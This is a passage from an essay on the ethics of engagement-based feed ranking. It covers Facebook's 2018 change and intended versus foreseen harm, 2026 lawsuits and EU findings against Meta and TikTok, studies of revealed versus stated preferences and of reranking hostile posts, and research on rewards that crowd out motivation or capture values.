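Philosophers distinguish between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it. A dentist may know that drilling a tooth will hurt, but she does not drill to cause pain. In a 1987 book on intention, Michael Bratman compared two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to demoralize the enemy, and the other bombs a weapons factory knowing that civilians next door will die. If the civilians moved away, the first pilot would have to change his plan to follow them, while the second would still bomb the factory. Only the first pilot intends the deaths, because he would adjust his plan to bring them about.

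Bratman's test gives different results for different effects of the 2018 change. Facebook clearly intended to increase comments, because falling comments led it to redesign its ranking within weeks. The loss of traffic that it had warned publishers would probably follow was also close to an intended effect, because showing less professionally made content was part of the plan. Zuckerberg foresaw that people would spend less time on the site and accepted this as a drawback. But nothing suggests that anyone at Facebook tried to revive outrage when it declined, so by this test outrage was not intended even in 2020.

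One might object that this separates things that belong together. Philippa Foot illustrated the difficulty in 1967 with explorers trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in the entrance. If they blow him up with dynamite, they can hardly say that they intended only to break him into small pieces and that his death was a side effect. Similarly, if Facebook intended to get as many comments as possible, and angry comments made up a good share of those it got, it may seem evasive to say that it intended the comments but not the anger.

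The proposed fixes are a reasonable answer to this objection. Facebook could have reduced the reward for deep reshares while continuing to reward comments between friends, and it did remove the reward for angry reactions without losing activity. No similar change could separate the man's death from the explosion. The objection would be much stronger if a company found that it could get comments only through anger and kept seeking them. Anger might then also help explain why the ranking survived, which would make anger one of the ranking's functions on Heyndels's view.

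Most people use the word "intentionally" less strictly than Bratman's test would suggest. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who has to decide on a new programme. His vice-president tells him that it will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. When asked, 82% of the participants said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally.

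Other participants heard the same story, except that the programme would *help* the environment. Only 23% of them said the chairman had helped it intentionally. He was equally indifferent in both versions, so the difference in answers must have come from the effect. Knobe concluded that people's moral judgement of a side effect influences whether they think someone brought it about intentionally.

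A defender of the strict distinction can reply that the participants were expressing blame, and that "intentionally" was the closest word available. Later studies give this some support. The philosopher Hugh McCann found that people were much less willing to say that the chairman *intended* to harm the environment than that he harmed it intentionally. This matters for the word "unintended" because someone could accept that Facebook's managers never intended the outrage and still hold that, by 2020, they were intentionally exposing people to it.

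Zuckerberg's position also differed from the chairman's in two ways that should make people more lenient. The vice-president says the harm is certain, whereas Facebook's researchers had correlations, early tests and complaints from political parties. The chairman says he does not care about the harm, while Facebook employed people to reduce it and adopted some of their proposals. Still, Facebook had received specific warnings and a specific remedy, and it declined to apply the remedy broadly if doing so would hurt the metric.

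Facebook therefore never intended the outrage, in the strict sense, but after the warnings it knew about the effect and accepted it. People who hear the outrage called only "unintended" will reasonably infer that nobody foresaw it.

### The duty to redesign

Winner had noticed the same problem with the word "unintended" in 1977. He wrote that unintended consequences "are not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom contains anything to prevent them. Facebook's 2018 scale is an example. Nobody wanted hostile comments, but the scale did not distinguish them from friendly ones, and the company did not plan to filter out even deleted and single-character comments until 2020.

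Van de Poel uses Winner's remark to support his view that designers eventually acquire a duty to redesign a system that keeps doing harm. From then on, they must design for the opposite value, and it is not enough that they don't intend the harm. On this view, what designers do after they learn of the harm matters more morally than their state of mind at launch.

He does not specify when the duty begins. A sensible minimum would be that the designers have good evidence of a systematic effect and know of a remedy likely to reduce it, and that someone with authority over the system has heard about both. Facebook had some evidence by November 2018, from its user surveys and the memo on comments. It had a proposed remedy by April 2019, and by April 2020 it had test results and had briefed its chief executive. By this standard, the duty had begun by the spring of 2020 at the latest. One could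 argue for an earlier date, because a company should not gain extra time by being slow to test a remedy.

The requirement about authority matters because the researchers who wrote the memos knew about the problem but could not change the ranking on their own. If the duty fell on whoever first noticed the problem, it would fall on the people least able to fulfil it, which is Wong's complaint about design methods that leave out the organization. The researchers could be expected to report what they found, and they did so repeatedly.

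The duty also requires demanding work. Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero removed one reward for hostility, but designing for the opposite value would mean finding out which exchanges leave people feeling closer and rewarding those. A critic might say that this asks too much, because nobody knows how to measure closeness well and a new proxy could fail like the old one. Those concerns justify testing a replacement cautiously, but they hardly justify keeping a measure that the company's own researchers had found to be misleading.

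### How courts and regulators have treated the question

In 2026 courts and regulators in the United States and Europe had to decide what social media companies owe to people their designs may harm. The main cases concerned young people's compulsive use, not political outrage, so none settled whether the 2018 ranking change was lawful. They do show that the law depends less on intention than one might expect.

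The first such lawsuit to reach a verdict was in Los Angeles, where a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, sued Meta (Facebook's parent company) and YouTube. She testified that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause.

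The jury found both companies negligent in March. It found that YouTube knew, or reasonably should have known, that its design was dangerous, or likely to be, when a minor used it in a foreseeable way (Los Angeles Superior Court, *Verdict Form — YouTube*, 2026). It found the same about Meta and Instagram (Los Angeles Superior Court, *Verdict Form — Meta*, 2026). It did not have to find that either company wanted to harm anyone, or even knew of the danger. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, wrote that the jury had determined the companies "knew", which is a stronger finding than the forms required.

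The jury awarded KGM $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. It recommended another $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. That finding does not require intent to harm, because malice under California's Civil Code includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, as well as conduct meant to injure them. The law thus has a category for people who know of a risk and go ahead anyway, much like Knobe's chairman.

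The verdict may not last. In June a judge refused to overturn it, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported, but Meta appealed in July. The verdict would also be hard to extend to the News Feed. Section 230, a federal law, shields companies from responsibility for what their users post, so the jurors had to ignore the content that KGM had seen. A plaintiff can fairly easily challenge endless scrolling without discussing content, but would have to discuss it to argue that a ranking favoured hostile posts over friendly ones.

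Other American cases depended on what Meta had told the public. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). In September another jury in the state found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about matters including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, as Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported. Meta's state of mind did matter in these cases, but when it made its statements rather than when it designed its products. A company can intend a product to do good and still deceive people about the harm it has found.

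Concealment was also central to a federal trial that opened in Oakland, California, in August. According to Law360's *'Profits Won'*, a lawyer for more than two dozen states told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young people's mental health, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class. The trial ended without a verdict. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) described the settlement as covering claims by 47 states.

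Rules that depend on what a company knew can favor companies that don't investigate. Facebook's critics could quote its surveys and memos because its researchers had studied the problem and written down what they found. A company that hadn't studied it would have had less to hide. The words "should reasonably have known" reduce this advantage, since a company can be liable for a danger it failed to look for.

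The European Union goes further in its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that arise from their designs, including foreseeable harm to users' well-being, and to take reasonable measures against them. This is close to a legal version of van de Poel's duty, except that it begins before any harm has occurred. On 10 July 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* that Meta had not adequately assessed these risks and had disregarded available information about how long minors used the platforms at night.

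Among other changes, the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Facebook's own researchers had proposed something similar for reshared posts in 2019 and 2020. Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the decision has a "contestable legal basis" and is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism.

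According to Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, the Commission had reached a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February. In November, the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because the recommendation algorithm risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok was disputing the Commission's account of what the feed does, which a company can do whatever it intended.

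## What users click on and what they say they want

Facebook's 2018 ranking relied on the assumption, common among large social media companies, that what people click on, comment on and linger over shows what they want to see. Preferences inferred from behaviour are called *revealed preferences*. *Stated preferences* are what people say they want when asked. If the two always matched, a company could serve its users well by ranking posts by engagement alone.

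### The argument for ranking by engagement

Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. People engage with what they value.
2. A platform can predict what each person will engage with.
3. A feed serves people if it shows them more of what they value.
4. Therefore, a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement serves people.

The claim about prediction is fairly well supported. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter ranked tweets by combining predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending two minutes on it. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

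The best reason to think that people engage with what they value is that behaviour is hard to fake. Anyone can say in a survey that she loves long articles about foreign policy, but reading one takes twenty minutes she could use for something else. Survey answers also reflect how people would like to appear, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. A company that overruled its users' behaviour because of a small survey could fairly be accused of deciding for adults what is good for them.

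The main objection is that people often act on impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, though she hopes he will put it somewhere else. If she had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be the right thing to do. Because eating the chips has a downside for her, doing so shows that she wasn't pretending to want them, but it doesn't show that she is glad she ate them.

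### Two selves sharing one feed

Kleinberg and colleagues turned this objection into a mathematical model. They assume the platform is run only to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users' behaviour rather than from greed.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who reads posts one at a time and has two selves. Her reflective self gains an average of *v* from each post while she is interested, and her interest continues after each post with probability *q*. For each post she reads, she gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. Her impulsive self reacts only to the post in front of her. With probability *p*, the post tempts her to read the next one without thinking. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to stay. They call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

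On average she reads 1/(1 − *q*) posts before her interest runs out, then another *p*/(1 − *p*) that she would rather have skipped. This gives:

Posts read = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W*·*p*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self can foresee all this, and if the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so she wants to read ten posts on average. The table shows what happens as the posts become more moreish.

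| Moreishness *p* | Posts read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

When *p* is 0.95, she would read 29 posts and end up 9 worse off than if she had stayed away, so she quits. A company that tracked only the length of her visits would see steady improvement and then suddenly lose her. Her visits are longest when *p* is 10/11, averaging 20 posts, and her net benefit is then zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, the content that maximizes use leaves the user with no net benefit.

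The company could also lengthen visits by finding posts that hold her interest for longer. If *q* rises to 0.95 and *p* is zero, she again reads 20 posts on average, but her net benefit is 20. The company therefore cannot tell from the average length of her visits whether she has gained a great deal or nothing.

Posts that are hard to put down are often more enjoyable too, so moreishness isn't always bad. If *v* in this example were 2 + *p* instead of 2, the user's benefit would rise from 10 to about 14.7 as *p* approached 0.68, and then fall. Engagement can also be a poor guide to benefit when users aren't acting on impulse. For example, a series of long instructional videos may keep someone watching for an hour when a short one would have answered her question. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide to benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally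 valuable.

One proposal is to use surveys to check engagement data rather than replace it, because surveys produce far less data than watching what people do. If changes that lengthen visits tend to make people less satisfied, the platform would rely less on engagement.

The model assumes that people judge correctly what is good for them when they reflect, which is debatable. Someone who planned to read about foreign policy but watched funny dog videos instead may have been better off. The model also can't show how moreish any real feed is. Researchers have to study that by comparing what a platform shows people with what they say they want.

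### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues made this comparison in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, since a feed might be angry only because someone follows angry people.

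Participants rated both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility towards the other side and how it made them feel about each side.

The table gives the main differences between the ranked and the chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

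| Measure | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. But for political tweets, they preferred those in the chronological set to those in the ranked set. The ranked tweets left readers a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to be happier and less angry, since platforms test whether their rankings bring people back.

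The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets one by one is different from scrolling past them. Reader bias probably doesn't explain the differences in the tweets' content, because the AI model GPT-4 gave broadly similar ratings. The audit may understate the ranking's effect, because people choose whom to follow partly based on what the ranking has shown them, so it had probably influenced the chronological tweets too.

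### The cost of asking people what they want

An alternative is to rank tweets by what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the one Twitter's ranking produced.

However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Ranking by stated preference may therefore reinforce people's existing views. The simulated feed also did not make readers feel significantly better or worse about either side than Twitter's did.

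This doesn't show that a platform should go back to ranking by engagement, which can also favour like-minded posts. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (2023), the 51 participants on the far left saw about 22% more of their far-left friends' tweets than they would have without the ranking. Seeing more of the other side isn't always good either. In a field experiment cited in *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, American Twitter users became more polarized after seeing posts by the opposing party's opinion leaders.

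The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement. People might have welcomed polite tweets from political opponents if there had been more of them. Many tweets also tied, because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the selected tweets showed much less hostility towards the other side, and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. A platform could therefore avoid much of the problem, but only by adding an aim of its own to what users asked for.

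### Switching the ranking off

A feed can contain more hostility without making its users more hostile. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested this in several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. One gave people a chronological feed, one showed them fewer posts from like-minded sources, and one removed reshared posts, a more drastic version of a remedy that Facebook's staff had proposed in 2019. None had a detectable effect on *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

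These results count against the idea that a platform could calm its users within weeks by turning off its ranking. But the participants had already been using ranked feeds, perhaps for years, so the results don't rule out an earlier effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of both switching the ranked feed on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023, when X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

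Switching off the ranked feed for people who had been using it did not significantly change any of the political attitudes measured, which agrees with the Meta result. Moving from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations compared with staying on the chronological feed, and led people to give more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. It also made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

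Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effects differed because people keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed. People who moved to that feed began following more conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts if they later returned to a chronological feed. This could help explain the Meta result too. Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately turned off X's default feed react differently from those who had not. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but could not adjust for unrecorded ones, such as a wish for control.

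### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed changes almost everything a person sees, so it is an imprecise test of whether hostile posts matter. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) left most of the feed unchanged. They ran a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign, using an AI model to find posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic norms.

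The model checked each political post for eight features, including support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. They made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days without changes, a browser extension pushed these posts far down the feed for some people and added more for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

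After a week of seeing fewer hostile posts, people rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more of these posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The uncertainty is large, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, but the two experiments found effects in opposite directions, as we would expect if the posts caused them.

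Piccardi and colleagues also put short surveys in the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported increases of similar size. These effects on emotion had disappeared by the final survey. Neither change to the feed significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted, though the researchers note that a larger study might find small differences.

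The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and ran for much longer. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to submit ranking algorithms, chose three with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. They then tested all five on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants each had one algorithm or none on all three platforms:

- *Uprank Bridging* raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
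- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also lowered insults and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced some political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a conservative praising a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with others that an AI model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings.

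The table shows the average effect of all five together.

| Outcome | Effect | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 standard deviations | Yes |
| Gap in warmth between own and other party | −1.48 degrees out of 100 | No |
| Well-being | −0.003 standard deviations | No |
| Quality of experience on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations | Yes |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day | Yes |
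| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day | Yes |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day | Yes |
| Time on all three | −0.19 minutes a day | No |

The effect on polarization is very small. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap between the parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so a reduction of 1.48 degrees would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. They also compare it with Piccardi's 2.11 degrees, but Piccardi measured the change in warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues measured the change in the gap, which can also shrink if people cool towards their own party. That cooling seems to have accounted for about half of their effect.

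*Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization significantly, by 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations respectively. *Uprank Bridging* alone did not reduce it significantly. This might mean that lowering outrage matters more than raising kindness, but the study was too small to reliably distinguish the algorithms' effects.

The claim in the paper's subtitle, less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", holds for X but not for Facebook or Reddit. Participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook on the computers where the extension ran, so losing 0.37 minutes is a drop of nearly 7%, which a company might well resist. Still, the increase on X shows that ranking by engagement doesn't necessarily maximize use, let alone benefit users most.

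The algorithms also made people's experience slightly worse, as measured by survey questions such as whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* did the most harm. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about political opponents may be unpleasant to read, or that more testing with users would have helped. In either case, a platform that wants both calmer politics and happier users may have to give up some of one for the other.

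### Whether the ranking or the users supply the hostility

Users both write hostile posts and react to them. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) found that posts about political opponents attracted more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, though the researchers could not tell how much the platforms' algorithms contributed. In Milli's simulation, people who chose for themselves kept most of the posts attacking the other side. People therefore want some of this hostility, and ranking posts by a perfect measure of what they want would not remove it.

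But the ranking adds to the hostility that users supply. Twitter's algorithm selected angrier and more hostile tweets than people would have seen from the accounts they followed, and readers did not want more of the political tweets it selected. Piccardi's experiment shows that how much hostility people see in a feed affects how they feel about the other party, at least for a week.

A recent study of X suggests how a ranking can end up promoting posts that its users don't endorse. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their personal values, such as caring for others or respect for tradition, and used an AI model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to them. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation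 of 0.30, while the posts that the ranking promoted tended to go against them, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the promoted posts slightly matched Republicans' values.

Epstein and colleagues then compared users' behavior with their stated values. Likes and reposts matched those values fairly well, but replies hardly matched them at all, and for Democrats they ran slightly against them. People may often reply to object. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, a ratio close to the one between comments and likes in Facebook's 2018 formula. A user who argues with a post she dislikes could then see more posts like it and argue with those too.

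If this is right, the weak point in the case for engagement is the assumption that every kind of engagement signals approval. A like may be decent evidence that someone values a post, but a reply is much weaker evidence. However, the data on individual behaviour cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the feedback loop still needs an experimental test. They also studied values in general rather than hostility. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement might therefore spread hostility partly by favouring political posts in general.

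None of these experiments could measure how a ranking changes what people write. Each altered the feeds of at most a few thousand participants, while politicians, journalists and everyone else went on writing for the platforms' usual rankings. The Polish party that blamed Facebook for its negative posts was describing a ranking's effect on writers. Stray and colleagues expect that authors would write more constructively if a whole platform adopted one of their algorithms, but testing that would require changing the ranking for authors and readers alike.

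## Rewards that change what people care about

A reward can change what people value as well as what they do, and withdrawing it may then not undo the damage. Other rewards change only behavior. A pupil who picks thin books to win a prize may love long novels as much as ever, and the teacher in the two-task model stopped encouraging curiosity only because the bonus made other work pay better.

The usual test is to remove the reward and see what happens. Suppose a girl reads 20 pages an evening for pleasure, and 30 while the reading programme is running. If she goes back to 20 when it ends, the prize changed only her behaviour. If she drops to 10, the prize has probably weakened her own wish to read, an effect known as *crowding out*. She might also keep choosing thin books and tallying them without a prize, because she now thinks the point of reading is to finish books. The philosopher C.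 Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture*.

### Children who drew less

Until the 1970s many psychologists explained behaviour by the rewards that followed it. Play and exploration were hard to explain this way because people and animals seemed to do both without any outside reward, as *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) recounts. If some activities are rewarding in themselves, what happens when somebody adds an outside reward?

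Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested the effect of rewards in 1973 at a nursery school on the Stanford University campus. They chose 51 children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens and asked each to draw for a few minutes. Some agreed to draw in order to win a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others received the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and the rest received nothing.

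One to two weeks later, teachers put the pens out during free play without offering certificates, while observers watched from behind a one-way mirror. Children who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those who had received nothing and 18.1% for those who had received a surprise certificate.

The surprised children are the most informative group. They got the same certificate and did the same drawing as the children who expected the award, so neither the award itself nor boredom with the pens can explain the difference. Drawing *in order to* get the award made the difference. But all the children already liked drawing, so the experiment does not show how an award affects a child who would rather not draw at all.

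### The dispute over the averages

By the 1990s there were about a hundred experiments of this kind, and two teams of psychologists drew opposite conclusions from them. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments in 1994 and found that rewards in general did not reduce intrinsic motivation. They found harm only when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task, and thought teachers could easily avoid it.

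Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They mainly measured how much people chose to do an activity after the reward ended, but also how interesting people said it was. The table gives their results in standard deviations.

| Reward | Effect on free choice | Effect on stated interest |
|---|---|---|
| Tangible, for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
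| Tangible, for finishing | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Tangible, for doing well | −0.28 | Not significant |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

The teams disagreed partly about which tasks to average together. Deci and colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, and that people have little interest in a dull task for a reward to reduce. If a prize lowers interest in an enjoyable puzzle by 0.4 and raises interest in a dull one by 0.4, the average effect is zero, but a teacher who relied on that average would make students less interested in the enjoyable puzzle by offering a prize for it.

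In a new analysis in 2001, Cameron and Pierce, with Katherine Banko, separated interesting tasks from dull ones. For interesting tasks, they too found that expected, tangible rewards did harm when only loosely tied to performance. They still found no general harm from rewards for meeting a standard, and they found that rewards could increase interest in dull tasks.

The remaining disagreement is therefore narrower than one would expect from the papers' titles, some of which call the harm a "myth". Both teams would expect harm if a school promised keen readers prizes merely for finishing books, but they would disagree about prizes for reading well. Deci and colleagues also found that tangible rewards tended to do more harm to children than to university students, which matters because schools use so many such rewards.

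A 2017 study by Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky later challenged the removal test itself. They had people choose repeatedly between a work task and something more relaxing, and paid them for the work for a limited time. When the pay stopped, people did less work than before it began, as crowding out predicts, but they soon returned to their original level or exceeded it. Goswami and Urminsky attributed the drop to people wanting a break after working hard for the money.

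An experimenter who watches for only a few minutes after the last payment could easily mistake a temporary break for a loss of interest. This is a serious problem for many of the laboratory studies. It is less of a problem for the Stanford study, because the children had at least a week to recover from six minutes of drawing.

### Fines at the day-care centres

Penalties can have lasting effects too. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to wait with any children whose parents came late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They cancelled the fine sixteen weeks into the study. The other four centres never had one.

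The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Late pick-ups across the six centres first fell, from 47 to 39 in the first week of the fine, then rose to 68 the next week and to 103 two weeks after that.

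The best-known explanation is that parents stopped feeling guilty. Before the fine, they may have seen the teacher as a kind person whose patience they should not abuse. Afterwards they were customers buying extra childcare. At 10 shekels it was cheap, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 an hour. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues call this account "intuitively powerful".

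However, it does not easily explain the last four weeks. After the charge ended, parents could have gone back to treating the extra time as a favour. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

In their other explanation, parents' values stay the same, but they learn how the owner responds to lateness. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who came late, so a parent might have worried that the centre would eventually expel her child. The small fine made the owner seem unlikely to do that. Parents tested this by coming later and later, found that nothing worse happened, and had no reason to stop when the fine was removed. The gradual rise in lateness fits this explanation well, but Gneezy and Rustichini say their data cannot rule out either one.

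The removal test therefore can't show by itself that what people care about has changed. If behaviour does not return to its old level, some effect has lasted, but it may be a change in what people believe about others.

Fines do not always backfire. A French city later introduced a fine for late pick-up at its municipal day-care centres, and after a year lateness had fallen. The city had involved parents in planning the fine and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. The city's justification may have preserved parents' sense that lateness wrongs somebody, while the threat of exclusion meant that they risked more than a fine. Either would have prevented what happened in Haifa, so the French result doesn't show which explanation is right.

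### Autonomy and meaning

Deci and Ryan explain crowding out by a loss of autonomy. They hold that people need to feel that their actions are their own. A child who draws for a certificate feels that somebody else is directing her, and enjoys drawing less. Praise can have the opposite effect because she learns from it that she is good at something. The theory also explains why unexpected awards do no harm, since people cannot be controlled by an award they don't expect.

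Lepper and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they called "overjustification". A child who has drawn for a certificate concludes that she did it for the certificate. She has reinterpreted her own motive, much as the parents in Haifa may have reinterpreted the teacher's kindness. On this view, a reward does damage by changing how people interpret the situation.

Gneezy and Rustichini found some support for this in another experiment, in which people answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Everyone received 60 shekels for attending. People who were also promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than people who were offered no further payment. The tiny payment seems to have made people treat the test as a badly paid job rather than a favour to the researchers. But the researchers measured performance while the payment was on offer, so the result is little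 evidence of whether people's motives had changed for good.

The two explanations suggest different remedies for the reading programme. If autonomy is the problem, the school should let pupils choose their own goals and avoid pressing them. If meaning is the problem, it should consider what a prize implies, because children take a pizza for every ten books as a sign that reading is a chore adults have to reward. Both explanations could be true, and a surprise gift to the class at the end of term would avoid both problems as long as the school did not make a habit of it.

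### Nguyen's argument about value capture

Crowding out weakens a motive a person already had. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, is concerned with people who remain highly motivated, but by the wrong thing. The paper begins with a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends turned down the opera because it offered too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

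He defines value capture by three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or that are still forming.
2. Their surroundings present an explicit version of some value, usually simplified, standardized or expressed as a number.
3. That version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes Nguyen's shorter description of the last step of value capture: "the simplified version takes over". An academic may still sincerely say, as she always did, that she cares about truth and wisdom, yet judge every article she writes by its citations. Nguyen calls this *application capture*, because she still holds the value but uses the citation count to apply it.

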